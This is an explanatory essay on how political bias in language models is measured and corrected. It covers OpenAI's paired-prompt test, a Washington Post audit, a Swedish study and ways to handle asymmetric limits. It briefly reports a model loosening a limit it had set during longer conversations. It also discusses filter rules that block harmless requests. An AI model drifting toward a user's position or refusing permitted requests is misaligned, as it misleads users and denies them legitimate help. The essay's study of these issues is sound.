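OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The wording of the questions ranges from emotionally charged liberal, through neutral, to emotionally charged conservative. A grader looks for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or amplifying the user's anger, and scores each answer for bias from 0 to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote scored above zero, so zero isn't a realistic target.

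OpenAI's models stayed close to neutral on neutral and mildly slanted questions. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and the liberal ones had a stronger effect than the conservative ones. The models may be asymmetric, but the questions may also differ in strength. In one pair about the US border, the liberal version mentions racism and dying children, and the conservative version describes an invasion and asks for the military. The numbers 3 and −3 are exact opposites, but nobody can measure whether these two questions are equally provocative.

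OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias. This figure looks better than it is because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that 5.75 percent of US conversations on its consumer app touch on politics, policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent concern elections or voting. If ChatGPT's users were similar and all the biased answers were about elections, up to 2 percent of election answers could be biased. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (October 2026) still referred to the 2025 test and gave no new scores.

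### What paired prompts miss

A model can argue equally well for both sides when asked to and still take one side when the prompt doesn't specify which. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a 2026 test in which the Washington Post asked models about political issues and counted which side's arguments appeared in the answers. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 43 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7 percent. In its other answers, Claude presented both sides.

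According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the Washington Post's test limited answers to 30 words. That leaves little room for two arguments, so the test probably found more one-sided answers than users would normally see. But lack of space doesn't explain why the omitted argument was nearly always the right-leaning one. GPT-5.5 gave only one exclusively right-leaning answer.

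The result also depends on where the auditor puts the middle. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports a test in which six models wrote just over 148,000 texts about 107 issues in Swedish politics. The researchers compared the texts with the parties' positions in the 2026 election campaign. The models favoured no single party and usually ended up near the middle, though Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. The Swedish and American tests differ in many ways, but part of the difference in their results may come from where each test puts the middle. For example, a publicly funded health system counts as left-leaning in the American test, but Sweden already has one.

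Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests also mostly use single questions, so they can't detect a model that gradually moves toward the user's position during a conversation. Results from Anthropic's safety tests are a reason to check for this. Mythos 5.1 handled 99.67 percent of single harmful election requests safely, but behaved appropriately throughout only 90 percent of longer conversations. The conversations were also harder in other ways, so length alone may not explain the difference. But reviewers of its longer conversations on other subjects noticed that the model sometimes loosened a limit it had already set.

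### What to do about a bias

The most direct remedy is to make both limits remove the same amount on average. In the example with a bias of −0.03, raising the upper limit by 3 would reduce each cut from 5 to 2. Both sides would then lose 0.02 per step, and the bias would disappear. However, larger values would get through, and the limit may have been meant to stop them. The system's operator could also leave the limits alone and add 0.03 at every step. Either correction is right only for the inputs the auditor measured, so someone has to repeat the measurement when the inputs change.

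The bias doesn't have to be known as precisely if a restoring force pulls the system toward a fixed point. Without that pull, a bias of −0.03 per step moves the system by −300 over 10,000 steps. With a pull of 1 percent per step, the system settles 3 below the fixed point, and with a pull of 10 percent, it settles 0.3 below. The pull also resists changes that people want, which is why ByteDance removed it from its training of reasoning models.

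An expiry date can keep the rules people add after incidents from accumulating. Suppose a company adds one filter rule per month, each blocking 0.5 percent of harmless requests, and every rule lapses after a year unless someone shows that it is still needed. If nobody renews any, the company never has more than 12 rules, which together block at most 5.8 percent of harmless requests. The expiry date doesn't help if managers renew rules without looking at them.

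The operator may also decide to keep the bias, and should then record why it wants the asymmetry and how large it may become. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against attempts to get around its cyber safeguards while it works on reducing false alarms. A maximum false-alarm rate and a review date would make a decision like this much easier to audit.

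### When the two sides should differ

The main objection to these tests is that equal treatment is often wrong, as with a safety filter whose misses do far more harm than its needless refusals. In politics, the facts may favour one side. The Decoder points out that some right-leaning positions in the Washington Post's test conflict with scientific consensus. Anthropic's test also rewards answers with equally strong evidence for both sides, so an accurate model would lose points on a question where the evidence favours one side.

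An auditor can still measure an intended asymmetry by comparing the result with the intended value instead of zero, but the audit takes longer. Suppose a company accepts a bias of −0.02 per step and the real bias is −0.03. Detecting the difference of 0.01 takes about 78,000 steps, or about 20,000 with a log of what the limits remove. That is nine times as many steps as detecting a bias of −0.03 would take if the target were zero.

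For example, the hypothetical safety filter with a threshold of 1 percent should block about 942 harmless requests in every 10,000, give or take 30. If it blocks 1,100, either the filter has become stricter or users are asking different questions. The company can find out which by rerunning the filter on a saved sample of old requests. If it blocks more of them than before, the filter has changed.
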